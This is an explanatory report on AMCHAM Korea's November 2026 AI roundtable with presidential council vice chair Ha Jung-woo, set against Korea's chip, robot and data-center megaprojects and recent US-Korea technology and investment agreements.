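# The AMCHAM Korea roundtable with Ha Jung-woo on US-Korea AI cooperation, November 2026

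## What happened at the roundtable, and who took part?

The American Chamber of Commerce in Korea (AMCHAM Korea) held a closed-door roundtable on artificial intelligence on Wednesday 25 November 2026 at its office in Yeouido, in western Seoul. AMCHAM is a business association that represents its member companies to the Korean government. The guest was Ha Jung-woo, vice chair of the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which coordinates Korean AI policy. Seven US companies sent representatives: Apple, Amazon Web Services, Corning, Palo Alto Networks, PTC, Qualcomm and UL Solutions. James Kim, AMCHAM's chairman and chief executive, also took part.

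Participants discussed US-Korea cooperation on AI and the Korean government's ambition to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. Nobody announced an agreement, a sum of money or a deadline.

### What is on the record

Kim and Ha each made only a few sentences of public remarks. *AMCHAM, AI policy chief discuss ways to deepen US-Korea cooperation* (Lee, 2026) gives the fullest English version. Kim said that AMCHAM "strongly supports" the top-three ambition and that the two countries' strengths offer "tremendous opportunities for bilateral cooperation". He added that AMCHAM would keep working with the government towards a predictable, business-friendly policy environment. Ha said that Korea was building its AI industry around three investment megaprojects in semiconductors, AI data centers and physical AI (AI that senses and acts in the physical world, as in robots), and that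 it would widen international cooperation in infrastructure, energy, AI safety and cybersecurity. Neither man named a company, a law or a joint project, though Kim's remark about the policy environment came closest to a request and Ha's list of areas for cooperation came closest to an invitation.

AMCHAM's summary of the conversation is broader and vaguer. It says participants "discussed" more data centers and other infrastructure, better chips, AI models and software, the role of global technology companies, and faster adoption of AI in manufacturing. They also talked about AI safety, cybersecurity and international standards. Verbs like "discussed" and "explored" could describe either a detailed negotiation or a passing remark, so the list shows what was on the agenda but little more.

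황 (2026), in *암참, 하정우 AI전략위 부위원장과 한·미 AI 협력 강화 논의*, wrote for the news site iNews24 that participants looked for ways to link Korea's advanced manufacturing with America's AI technology. This is more pointed than Lee's English text, which refers only to the two countries' "complementary strengths." The Korean wording implies that Americans bring the AI and Koreans bring the factories. Ha would be unlikely to accept that division of labor as permanent, since he had argued in August that Korea must be able to build leading AI models of its own.

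Nearly all of this information comes from AMCHAM, the host. 황 published before noon on the day of the roundtable and attributed the news to an AMCHAM announcement. 이데일리's *암참, 하정우 AI전략위 부위원장과 간담회…'한미 AI 협력 확대 논의'* (2026) followed within the hour, and the English-language papers followed in the afternoon. Lim (2026), in *AmCham hosts Korea-US AI talks with Apple, AWS and Qualcomm*, named the same seven companies as Lee and 황, reported the same message from Ha, and used photographs that AMCHAM had supplied. The reports most likely draw on a single press release, so together they count as roughly one piece of evidence.

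It is unknown what the companies asked for, whether Ha promised them anything, whether anyone disagreed, or whether the group will meet again. None of these reporters named a US government official among the participants or said whether the seven companies were the only ones there.

### The vocabulary of the agenda

An *AI data center* is a site full of specialized chips for training and running AI models. Engineers usually measure its size by the power it draws, in megawatts or gigawatts (one gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor). In Korea, a large electricity user must pass a *grid impact assessment* before it can connect to the power grid, so a large data center needs a permit as well as enough power.

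The main chips in such a site are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. They need data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stacks beside the processor. Korean companies are leading suppliers of this *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM).

A *foundation model* is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Sovereign AI* is AI that a country can build and run without foreign permission. A country can have its own foundation model but no frontier model, and much of the Korean debate is about that gap.

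Korean officials also use the term "AI transformation", or AX, for the spread of AI through factories, public services and daily life. The *AI Basic Act*, in force since January 2026, is the general law covering all of this.

### The companies on the list, and some that are not

The seven companies sell quite different things:

- Apple sells phones and computers that run AI features, and it designs many of the processors inside them.
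- Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents out computing power and access to AI models. In June 2025 it signed a partnership with the Korean conglomerate SK Group to build an AI data center in the city of Ulsan, as The Korea Times (2025) reported.
- Corning, a materials science company, makes display glass and the optical fiber that carries data within and between data centers.
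- Palo Alto Networks sells cybersecurity products and services.
- PTC sells software with which manufacturers design products and manage the data about them.
- Qualcomm designs chips that run AI directly on phones, cars and other devices.
- UL Solutions tests and certifies products for safety, and promotes similar checks for AI systems.

As a group, they match the agenda items on infrastructure, factories and security better than the one on AI models. The published list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta or Nvidia. At least two of these companies have other links to AMCHAM. AMCHAM Korea's *ICT & AI* page lists OpenAI's head of policy for Korea as an adviser to the chamber's technology committee and a Google Korea manager as one of its co-chairs.

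Five of the seven companies presented at an AI forum that AMCHAM held in Seoul on 2 July 2026, so some of their views are public. *AMCHAM launches AI leadership council in Korea* (Lee, 2026), a Korea Herald article that AMCHAM reposted, summarizes several of the talks. Helen Teixeira of Palo Alto Networks urged companies to build defenses before attackers acquire more advanced AI weapons. Jason Chang of UL Solutions argued for governance and verification. Alex Kim, who runs PTC in Korea, said that how a company's data is structured and connected matters more than how much it has, and that firms must redesign how they operate to get the full value of AI. AWS presented customer cases, and Qualcomm's head in Korea gave the opening keynote, on AI agents. Each speaker described a problem that their company sells a solution to, which is normal at a trade event. The talks are still better evidence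 of what these companies want from Korea than anything published about the November meeting.

### AMCHAM Korea and its AI Leadership Council

AMCHAM is a private association, not an arm of the US government. Its membership extends well beyond technology. The board listed in AMCHAM Korea's *The Journal* (2025) included representatives of insurers, a hotel company and a private school. It also had vice chairs from Apple Korea and Qualcomm and governors from UL Solutions and Corning, so at least four of the seven companies at the roundtable had recently helped govern the organization that hosted it.

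AMCHAM does much of its visible lobbying in meetings with officials. In April 2026 Kim met the chairman of Korea's Financial Services Commission to discuss foreign investment and financial regulation, according to the commission's own notice (FSC, 2026). That month AMCHAM also called for regulatory reform at its annual business seminar (Jeon, 2026, *AMCHAM calls for regulatory reform to power Korea's AI growth*). The chamber also stays in close contact with the US Embassy. *AMCHAM hosts US Ambassador Steel for 1st business community meeting* (Nam, 2026) describes an August breakfast where a small group of executives told the new ambassador, Michelle Steel, about their difficulties in Korea, and she promised to work with AMCHAM on them.

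The closest precedent for the roundtable was AMCHAM's event with Prime Minister Han Seong-sook on 11 September. About 200 people heard Han and Kim talk on stage, and executives from the larger member companies then had lunch with Han in private. Lim (2026), in *PM Han, AmCham seek deeper Korea-US investment ties*, reported that Han asked members to propose projects involving both Korean and American companies, a more concrete request than any in the published statements of 25 November. Journalists could hear the on-stage talk in September, but no part of the roundtable with Ha was public.

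AMCHAM launched its AI Leadership Council at the July forum, before about 150 people. Kim chairs it, and the members include senior executives from Apple, AWS, Qualcomm, JPMorgan and OpenAI. It is a consultative body: executives give policymakers the industry's view of proposed policies, and the group has no formal role in making them. The forum's program, AMCHAM Korea's *AMCHAM AI Forum 2026* (2026), set out four themes:

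- regulatory alignment and cross-border data flows
- infrastructure
- the use of AI in industry
- risk management and certification.

The last three came up again in November. Lee and 황 do not mention regulatory alignment or cross-border data flows in their accounts of the roundtable, unless Kim's phrase about a predictable policy environment was meant to cover them. Participants may have raised both in private.

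There is little public record of the AI Leadership Council's activity since July. AMCHAM named the council in September as one of its channels to the government, and 황 wrote in November that AMCHAM uses it to pass on members' opinions and continue consultations on AI policy. Neither report connects the council with a particular proposal or policy change.

### Ha Jung-woo and the presidential council

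Ha ran the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the Korean internet company Naver, before becoming the country's first presidential secretary for AI. As secretary, he regularly dealt with American companies. At a forum in Gyeongju in October 2025, where the chief executive of AWS also spoke, Ha pointed to recent agreements with OpenAI and the investment company BlackRock, according to The Korea Times' *Korea set to drive next wave of AI progress as global benchmark* (2025).

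Ha ran for a seat in parliament in 2026 and lost. The post of presidential secretary for AI had been empty since April, and in early July the reporter 유 (2026) asked in a column, *'AI 3대 강국' 외치는데···사령탑은 언제 세울 건가*, when the government meant to fill it. A month later the vice chair's post at the presidential council was also vacant, 박 (2026) reported in *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다*. Ha became vice chair on 31 August. Lee Hae-min became the new presidential secretary for AI. Ha has since said that the council did not push urgent work hard enough while it lacked a leader.

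President Lee Jae Myung chairs the council, and Ha, as standing vice chair, holds the rank of minister. The council's mandate is to coordinate the government's AI policies and set their strategic direction (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks, vows push for homegrown AI*). Cabinet ministers and experts from outside government sit on it. In his inaugural address, Ha called it the country's highest "control tower" for AI policy (안, 2026, *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집"*).

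The actual powers are narrower than that title suggests. *하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야⋯독파모 방식도 재검토"* (최 and 안, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked Ha on his first day how the council could get its policies carried out, he named two means. First, the government's annual evaluation of ministries now includes their work on AI, so a ministry that neglects its AI tasks can expect a worse result. Second, the council reviews AI spending plans and gives an opinion on them, though the budget ministry keeps the authority to draw up the budget. Ha also said that the presidential secretary's office is staff to the president, while the council leads large projects that no single ministry can manage alone. Even there the council depends on others. When asked what would follow the state program for Korean foundation models, Ha said the science ministry would have to produce a plan first.

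A plenary meeting that Ha chaired on 6 November gives an idea of what the council can decide alone. According to 박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, about 60 members and agency heads took up a framework for future AI legislation and an expansion of the council's internal task forces. Under the framework, ministries should consider amending the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before they draft new ones. There was a strong case for some order, because members of the current parliament and the government had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the whole previous four-year term. But the framework does not bind legislators or limit what parliament can pass.

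Kim Kyung-man, an experienced official who had presented the science ministry's AI policy at AMCHAM's July forum, moved to the council in September in a reshuffle that 김 (2026) described in *'정책통' 엄열·'실행력' 김경만…국가 AI 컨트롤타워 실무 투톱 구축*. So AMCHAM's members already knew at least one senior figure on Ha's staff.

At the council's first-anniversary briefing on 8 September, Ha said that government and companies had to act as "one team", with the state supplying laws, institutions and budgets while companies do the work and pay for research and development. He was speaking about Korea's domestic AI industry, as 안 (2026) reported in *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"*. His public statements don't make clear whether he would offer American companies the same terms. If he did, he would depend largely on other officials to deliver his side of the bargain. He can bring ministers together and argue for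 a project's budget. He has also promised to tackle the approvals that hold up data centers, but other authorities have to issue them.

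## What does Korea plan to build?

On 29 June 2026, President Lee appeared on television beside the chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Group to announce the three megaprojects that Ha later described to the American companies. The new chip plants in the southwest alone would cost 800 trillion won (about $520 billion at the time), more than the whole national budget for 2026. Companies would pay for almost everything, while the state would supply power, water, land, permits and a much smaller amount of money.

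### The top-three goal

The megaprojects are meant to make Korea one of the top three AI powers, a goal that predates Lee's government. His predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, said in September 2024 that Korea would get there by 2027, and Lee campaigned on the same aim in 2025. Because the US and China are far ahead of everyone else, Korea is effectively competing for third place.

Korea's AI ranking varies by index. It came sixth in Tortoise Media's Global AI Index of September 2024 and fourth, just behind India, in a Stanford University ranking based on 2024 data. Such indexes combine many measures of research, talent, investment and infrastructure, so a country can move several places when the compilers change the weights. Both rankings also predate the megaprojects.

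The government's own targets are more concrete, but few of them match what these indexes measure. Korea could meet them all and still miss third place in an index that gives most weight to models and research. Lee (2026) lists four targets in *대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트 브리핑*, a summary for Pusan National University's semiconductor institute. Korean firms should supply half of the materials, parts and equipment that chipmakers use, and the country should have 100,000 chip workers. Its share of humanoid robots should rise from 1% to 20%, and its manufacturing productivity from sixth in the world to first. BNN Bloomberg's *Key facts on South Korea's three chip and AI 'mega projects'* (2026) adds two more targets: a place among the top three AI robot powers, and first place in physical AI by 2030. For data centers, the Edaily reporter Kim says the aim is to be the largest AI hub in the Asia-Pacific region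 by 2030.

### Chips, robots and data centers

The largest planned project is a second base for making memory chips, around the city of Gwangju in the southwestern region of Honam. Samsung and SK Hynix, the world's two largest memory chipmakers, would each build two plants there and spend 400 trillion won. Neither company has firmly committed. Samsung's chairman described Gwangju as a candidate site, and SK Hynix said it would spend in stages, depending on market demand and board approval.

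The government also wants to speed up work on the existing chip cluster at Yongin, south of Seoul. *"서남권 800조원 등 전례 없는 투자"⋯반도체·피지컬AI·AI데이터센터 대도약* (안, 2026) reports that the last plants in Yongin's two industrial complexes would open seven and twelve years ahead of schedule, and that the country's memory capacity would double within five years. Another 81 trillion won would go into high-bandwidth memory plants in the central Chungcheong region. The southeast would specialize in materials, parts and equipment. Park Jae-guen, a semiconductor expert at Hanyang University, said in *'Race against time'* (Park, 2026) that the aim was to keep Korea's edge over China and other competitors.

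Korea's plans for physical AI have no overall investment figure. The industry ministry plans to put at least 1,000 specialized robots a year into Korean factories, working through an alliance of about 1,500 organizations. It aims to have humanoid robots for ten industries on the market in 2028 and 10,000 trained specialists within five years. At Saemangeum, on the west coast, investment by Hyundai Motor Group would help start a robot foundry and a cluster of parts makers. Samsung's *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026), a disclosure to investors, includes a plan for a humanoid production line in the southeastern city of Gumi. The ministry also wants a Korean foundation model for robots, partly to reduce dependence on foreign ones.

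The data center project belongs to SK, Naver, and GS, an energy and retail conglomerate. In the first phase, SK would build 5 gigawatts, GS 2.4 and Naver 1, at sites that include Ulsan, Donghae and Sejong. SK would then expand its capacity to 15 gigawatts by 2035, bringing the national total to 18.4. For comparison, Samil PwC's *Q&A로 보는 '3대 메가프로젝트'* (2026) puts the capacity of all Korean data centers in 2026 at 2.57 gigawatts.

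The timetable for the first phase is hard to take literally. Several reports say the companies will invest 550 trillion won by 2029, but the government aims to start construction in the first half of 2028, which would leave the builders less than two years to spend most of the money. Samil PwC writes that the sites will begin operating in stages from 2029, which is easier to believe.

안 notes that the 550 trillion won includes investment the three groups still have to attract. SK Telecom, which leads SK's part of the project, said in a regulatory filing that it was considering partners such as global technology companies and overseas investors. This need for outside money is probably the plan's clearest opening for American companies. But Theresia (2026), in *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*, published on the presidential office's website, writes that the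 data centers will give priority to Korean AI chips and software. The government may therefore welcome an American company as an investor or tenant while steering orders for chips and software to its Korean rivals.

### What the state provides

The government's main contribution is infrastructure. On the day of the announcement it promised faster supplies of electricity and water, as well as new "corporate-led" cities near the plants, The Korea Times reported. Bae (2026), in *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions*, gives more detail:

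- Underground cables and other measures would bring power to Yongin sooner, while the southwest would rely heavily on renewable and nuclear energy.
- Companies in the new cities would get sites to suit their needs. Their workers would get housing, schools and fast transport to the main hubs.
- A fast-track permit system would cut the time needed to develop an industrial complex, previously more than ten years, by over half.

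Electricity may also become cheaper. The government said it would pursue prices that vary by region and a separate tariff for AI data centers (여, 손 and 이, 2026, *"韓 대도약 전환점"…서남권 800兆 반도체·AI센터 띄운다(종합)*). Park describes that tariff as a discount.

Lee also said he would put an official in his own office in charge of the megaprojects and oversee them personally. He chairs a special committee on chips that handles part of the work. An American company with a problem at one of these sites would therefore probably need help from the president's office or a ministry rather than Ha's council.

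### Why the totals differ

Published totals for the program differ more than threefold, mainly because some count only the announced projects and others count everything Samsung and SK intend to spend in Korea.

| Total (trillion won) | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 1,350 | Southwestern chip plants (800) and first-phase data centers (550) | Data centers to 2029; no common end date for the plants |
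| 1,461 | The same, plus Chungcheong memory plants (81) and research on new chips (30) | As above; research over 15 years |
| 1,558 | The government's figure for three provincial regions | None given |
| About 2,500 | SK's long-term plans (2,100) and probably Samsung's Gwangju plants (400) | SK's data centers to about 2035 |
| 4,755 | All announced domestic plans of Samsung (2,655) and SK (2,100) | Samsung Electronics to 2040; SK mixed |

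이데일리's *반도체·AI에 1350조 쏟는다…정부, 첨단산업 메가프로젝트 시동* (2026) gives the total of 1,350 trillion won. Samil PwC gives the next total and lists each item. Theresia reports 1,558 trillion won without a breakdown, so 97 trillion won of the government's figure has no published explanation. Bae's "1,500 trillion" is presumably one of these totals, rounded.

For the figure of 2,500 trillion won, *AI·반도체에 2500조… '대한민국 대도약' 시동* (박, 2026) cites about 1,000 trillion for data centers and 1,100 trillion for chips. These are the same amounts as in SK Group's long-term plans. The total probably comes from adding Samsung's 400 trillion for Gwangju.

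The largest figure, 4,755 trillion won, is the least useful. Samil PwC reaches it by adding up Samsung's and SK's plans, and warns that both include some existing investment and may overlap with the government's list. The Korea Times' *Lee says mega development projects are for future, not approval ratings* (2026) nevertheless presents it as the total for the initiative. Much of the money would go to clusters that Samsung and SK were already building. *삼성, 2655조 '초대형 베팅'…광주 '반도체'·해남 'AI'·구미 '로봇'* (김, 2026) reports that Samsung Group intends to spend 2,030 trillion won at Pyeongtaek and Yongin, and only 625 trillion in Honam, Chungcheong and the southeast.

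The data center figures also overlap. SK's 1,000 trillion won for 15 gigawatts includes its 5 gigawatts in the first phase, so adding it to the 550 trillion won would count those 5 gigawatts twice. The two estimates are consistent, at about 65 trillion won per gigawatt.

In July, Financial News' *Top-Level Regulatory Exceptions for Semiconductor Mega-Zones* (2026) reported that officials expected about 957 trillion won in private investment from the megaprojects, a number that matches no combination of the June figures. The best total for the program as Lee announced it is 1,461 trillion won, because a reader can check every part of it.

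### How much is public money

Very little of this is state spending. In September the government proposed 21.3 trillion won for a 2027 budget category that includes the megaprojects, up 97.2% from 2026, according to Jun (2026), in *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*. The category also covers general support for AI, according to 김 (2026), in *총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설*, so the megaprojects alone would get less. It appears to include 4.7 trillion won for GPUs, data and skilled workers, which supports the national foundation model project.

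Other items are closer to the June plan. Financial News (2026) reported that the government proposed 2.6 trillion won for a new special account for chips, 1.5 trillion for the southwestern chip cluster and 3.1 trillion for physical AI. The government set aside only 20 billion won to make Korean AI processors work better with AI models and services, even though it wants those processors to have priority in its data centers.

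Samsung Electronics' plan averages about 163 trillion won a year until 2040, and SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, expects his group to invest more than 100 trillion won a year in Korea over the next decade. The state's 21.3 trillion won is about 8% of those two sums combined, though they cover more than the megaprojects. If Chey is right, much of SK's 2,100 trillion won would come after the next ten years or from outside investors.

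Some public money falls outside this budget category. In March the government said it would invest 50 trillion won in AI and chips over five years, including 10 trillion in 2026, as part of its effort to reach the top three. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Foster 'K-NVIDIA'* links the sum to the National Growth Fund, a policy fund for strategic industries. Some of this money may support the same companies and projects, so adding it to the megaproject totals would risk another double count.

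Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, by 181 votes to 34 with 36 abstentions. Spending totals 825 trillion won, about 4.1 trillion more than the government proposed. *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* (조, 2026) does not say whether parliament approved the full 21.3 trillion won.

It may not have, because the biggest dispute was over a related fund. The government wanted to put 162.3 trillion won of unusually high tax revenue, mostly from the chip boom, into a new Future Response Fund. Lee's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, had said the fund would support the megaprojects, DW reported. The two main parties agreed to cut the fund's 2027 spending from 45.4 trillion to 39 trillion won and to limit the government's power to change the fund's plans on its own. A smaller party, Rebuilding Korea, complained that party leaders had settled the matter behind closed doors.

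The fund ties the state's contribution to the same chip boom that the companies depend on. If memory prices fall, tax revenue and corporate investment will probably fall together. The government says the fund would also serve as a reserve for such years, but any money already spent on the megaprojects would not be available.

### Progress since June

So far the government has mainly worked on laws, budgets and planning. On 13 July ministers promised a new Mega-Zone Act and a revision of the special law on semiconductors by the end of the year, with what they called the highest level of regulatory exceptions for chip companies.

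The Korea Herald's *Lee to preside over meeting on 3 megaprojects* (2026) reported that Lee would chair the third public-private meeting on the program on 29 September, with senior executives from Samsung and SK present. Participants would check progress on the projects, but the main reports would cover how to make the areas around the sites livable. Those reports would come from the ministries of land, education, culture and health and the government's policy coordination office. This focus makes sense if the government thinks recruiting engineers will be harder than building the sites.

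Ha's council presented its second-year agenda on 8 September. Ha said the council had laid foundations in its first year and now had to deliver results that people would notice, for example in how the state handles complaints and taxes. *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차* (박, 2026) reports two international aims alongside the top-three goal: to make Korea an "irreplaceable" country in the AI supply chain and an AI partner that others trust.

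Being irreplaceable is a different aim from ranking third, because it depends on what other countries have to buy from Korea. Memory chips already give Korea some power over its buyers. American companies that buy those chips would presumably prefer suppliers they can replace, so Korea's aim may conflict with theirs.

### Objections and replies

The People Power Party, the main opposition, said the megaprojects were politically motivated. Lee replied on 4 July that if he had wanted to manage his approval ratings, he would have launched them before the local elections of 3 June. In that reply, he said little about the choice of regions. Honam, long a Democratic Party stronghold, would get all four of the new memory plants.

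In *3대 메가 프로젝트는 '호남 밀어주기?'…동남권은 '빈껍데기'*, Busan newspaper reporter 송 (2026) discusses the charge that the plan favors Honam and leaves the southeast an "empty shell". The government responds that the southeast will supply materials, parts and equipment to the whole industry. Samsung also listed investments in Gumi, Ulsan and Geoje, all in the wider southeast. But the official plan includes no sum for the region's chip industry comparable to Honam's 800 trillion won. Samsung cited power, water, workers and expected incentives as its reasons for choosing Gwangju, but some of these depend on the government's own choices, so they don't settle whether the plan favors Honam.

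Large groups dominate the list of investors, and small firms complained of being excluded from the megaprojects. In December, parliament approved 18.3 trillion won for the small-business ministry, an increase of 10.7%, and the ministry presented the money as a remedy for that exclusion, according to 방 (2026), in *중기부 "3대 메가프로젝트 소외 해결"...내년 예산 18.3조 국회 통과*.

Park points out that if chipmaking moves out of the capital region, workers may not want to leave the Seoul area and supply chains would be more dispersed. The government has responded to the first problem with the new cities and the September meeting on living conditions. Its 2027 budget proposal also included full tuition support at regional national universities, which might help train local workers. The government includes partner companies in the southwestern cluster, so some suppliers would move with the plants. Equipment makers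 in the southeast and packaging plants in Chungcheong would still be in other regions.

The best-supported objection is that the companies have not bound themselves to spend the money. In its disclosure, Samsung calls its plan "a guideline for reference" that may change with the market, and leaves the date of a board decision blank. SK attaches similar conditions. Samil PwC says that delays in permits, land purchases, environmental reviews or power lines could keep the planned investment from making Korean industry more competitive.

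The best reason to expect the money anyway is demand for chips. Samsung and SK were already expanding at Yongin, and Samsung's chairman said in June that the market expected demand to exceed supply even after aggressive investment. 여 and colleagues reported that the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, described global competition as a race to add production capacity whose winner would lead the future market. But if demand drives the plan, the companies will probably slow down when demand weakens, whatever they announced beside the president. A board vote to fund the first southwestern plant would be better evidence that the money is coming than any of the announced totals.

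## What have Seoul and Washington already agreed on AI?

American companies that want a share of the megaprojects do business under several agreements that Seoul and Washington have made since October 2025. The main ones on AI are a technology deal and an investment memorandum, neither of them legally binding. The memorandum involves far more money, but Korea has promised to invest that money, $350 billion, in the United States while its own data center builders look for outside investors.

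### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Bae Kyung-hoon, Korea's science minister, signed the US-Korea Technology Prosperity Deal on 29 October 2025, during President Donald Trump's state visit. The deal covers AI, quantum technology, biotechnology, space and 6G mobile networks. It commits no funding and binds neither country, according to McKenzie's *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (2025). Hoodline's *U.S. and South Korea Sign Groundbreaking MOU* (2025) reports that the participants only "intend to" cooperate and that either can end the arrangement by written notice.

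The passage on exports probably matters most to American companies. The two governments intend to promote AI exports across the "full stack", meaning hardware, models, software, applications and standards. *AI Exports Included in Agreements with Japan and Korea*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that they will also explore joint export deals "across Asia and beyond". The wording does not specify who would supply each layer. An American official could take it to mean Nvidia processors containing Korean memory and running American models, while a Korean official could expect it to include Korean processors and models too.

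Two other passages read more like American requests. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) says the US will work with Korean counterparts to reduce the burden on technology companies and digital platforms, especially where rules obstruct new ways of hosting data. That would benefit cloud companies such as AWS. Both countries are also to strengthen protection of sensitive technology. Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* says this includes "compute protection", or control over who gets access to advanced computing power.

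Korean coverage gave more weight to research. Asia Business Daily wrote that the promise of more joint basic research and staff exchanges had eased much of Korea's concern over the US designating it a "sensitive country".

Follow-up has been slow. Bae and Kratsios agreed to set up a working group at an AI summit in India in February 2026. Digital Today reported that Korea's science ministry and the US State Department would be responsible for it. The group has since held its kickoff meeting, according to MLex's *South Korea, US launch working group to implement technology-prosperity deal*.

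Cole Donovan, a former State Department official now at the Federation of American Scientists, warned in McKenzie's article that tangible results could take years, but said such deals could still lead to significant collaboration if both sides supported them enough. The State Department probably made that harder by closing its Office of Science and Technology Cooperation in 2025, months before it took on this work.

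### The $350 billion pledge

The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (14 November 2025) splits the pledge into $150 billion for American shipbuilding and $200 billion for other strategic sectors. The list of sectors puts AI and quantum computing together, after energy, semiconductors and others. In return the US lowered its tariff on Korean cars to 15% and gave a conditional assurance on chip tariffs. Korean companies had separately announced another $150 billion of direct investment in the US.

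The two governments set the terms for the $200 billion in a memorandum signed the same day, *대한민국 정부와 미합중국 정부 간의 전략적 투자에 관한 양해각서* (2025). It works roughly as follows:

- A US committee under the commerce secretary recommends projects, after consulting Korea, and the US president selects them. The deadline for commitments is 19 January 2029, the day before Trump's term ends.
- Korea then has at least 45 business days to pay the first installment. It need not pay more than $20 billion in any year, so the full sum would take at least ten years.
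- The US owns each project through a special company and splits the cash it produces equally with Korea, until each side has received what Korea is owed in principal and interest. After that the US takes 90%.
- The US should prefer Korean suppliers to similar foreign ones where it can.

Clause 25 states that none of this creates legal obligations, and Korea may refuse to fund a project. But if it refuses, it gives up part of its returns on that investment until the US has made up the difference, and the US may raise tariffs on Korean goods to any rate the president chooses.

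Prime Minister Han told AMCHAM's members in September that the investments must be commercially viable and benefit both countries, according to *PM stresses profitability of $350 bil. US investment pledge* (Yi, 2026). The memorandum includes a test of commercial viability, but the American committee applies it.

The first project is a gas-fired power plant at Encinal, Texas. In early September the governments still disagreed over who would bear cost increases and who would own the plant, according to *Korea's 1st US investment project stalled over unclear terms* (Nam, 2026). On 22 September the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, told parliament that Korea had chosen the project anyway. On 30 September the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Korea and the United States Announce Historic Strategic Investment Projects* (2026) put the plant's cost at $22.3 billion and its capacity at 6,472 megawatts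 by 2032. It also announced nuclear power projects and a plan to cooperate on liquefied natural gas in Alaska.

Korean officials described the Texas plant more cautiously. Choi (2026), in *Seoul selects first US investment project under $200b agreement*, reported that the builders would start with 1.4 gigawatts and use it to check demand and economic feasibility before adding the rest. The government expects the project to generate $43 billion to $45 billion over 20 years, which it says would cover the investment and financing costs. That claim works only if the figure is Korea's share alone or if Korea pays less than the full cost. Otherwise, Korea's half of the cash flow would be about $22 billion, enough to recover the principal but not to cover any interest.

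So far, these projects involve AI mainly as a source of electricity demand. The Texas plant would serve a state where chip factories and AI data centers are multiplying, so Korean investment may power data centers in the US before any American investment does the same in Korea.

### Pax Silica and the AI Exports Program

Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI and semiconductor supply chains. IANS's *S. Korean Vice FM attends Pax Silica Summit* (2026) reported that Korea's vice foreign minister, Kim Jina, outlined Seoul's chip strategy at the group's Washington summit in June 2026. India, the US and 34 other countries endorsed a declaration on AI innovation and trusted technology partnerships, according to Free Press Journal's *Pax Silica Summit* (2026).

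In November the US and nine partners signed a narrower text, the Pax Silica San Francisco Declaration, which is separate from the declaration President Lee made in the same city in July. It is unclear whether Korea was one of the nine. The signatories plan to set up five working groups to protect strategic technologies and infrastructure, but they imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) questioned how the members would finance and monitor their plans, which include a proposed $250 million fund. The fund would be less than a thousandth the size of Korea's investment pledge.

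The American AI Exports Program is the US government's effort to sell packages of American AI technology abroad. The export passage in the Technology Prosperity Deal has a similar aim, but there is no clear public evidence that Korea or a Korean company has a formal role in the program.

### The San Francisco summit

President Lee hosted an AI summit in San Francisco on 24 July 2026 for about 150 executives, investors, researchers and startup founders. The chief executives of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Broadcom met him that day, and the leaders of Samsung Electronics, SK, Hyundai Motor and Naver also attended, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea President Lee hosts US tech summit* (2026). None of the seven companies that later met Ha at AMCHAM appears in the main reports of the summit.

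Lee's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, valued the resulting projects at $950 billion. Yi (2026), in *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain*, listed the main parts. SK would supply technology companies with $750 billion worth of chips over five years. That figure includes a partnership with Nvidia worth more than $500 billion, which also covers data centers. Samsung and Broadcom signed a memorandum of understanding for a $200 billion partnership through 2030. The SK and Samsung figures add up to $950 billion, so the total is mostly expected chip sales by Korean companies. Naver's $10 billion plan for AI data centers around the world, with Nvidia and the Canadian investor Brookfield, seems to be in addition to that total.

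Some of the promises are firmer than others. Yi describes SK's deals as signed long-term agreements, while The Korea Times' *Korean, global tech firms agree on $950 bil. cooperation projects* (2026) reports that the companies agreed "to pursue" the projects. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company had already signed supply deals with Samsung and SK Hynix, but gave no amounts. By early December there was no clear public evidence that the Samsung-Broadcom memorandum had become a contract.

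Data centers are the part of the summit closest to Ha's agenda. The companies agreed to pursue joint investment in sites with a combined 5 gigawatts and 2 million GPUs, though officials did not say how much each company would pay. SK Telecom also plans a 2-gigawatt site with Nvidia's processors, due online in 2027. That would nearly match the combined capacity of all Korean data centers operating in 2026, and the site would open before the government expects construction to begin on the megaproject sites. It may be ahead of the others, or only its first part may open in 2027.

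Lee also asked the Americans to invest. He told Amodei he hoped for Anthropic's "special attention, investment and contributions", and he asked Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI to play greater roles in Korea's plans. Their replies in The Korea Times' *Lee meets OpenAI, Nvidia CEOs, calls for greater roles* (2026) were friendly and general. Amodei mentioned data centers as a possible area of cooperation and said Anthropic would sign a memorandum on AI security with Korea's science ministry.

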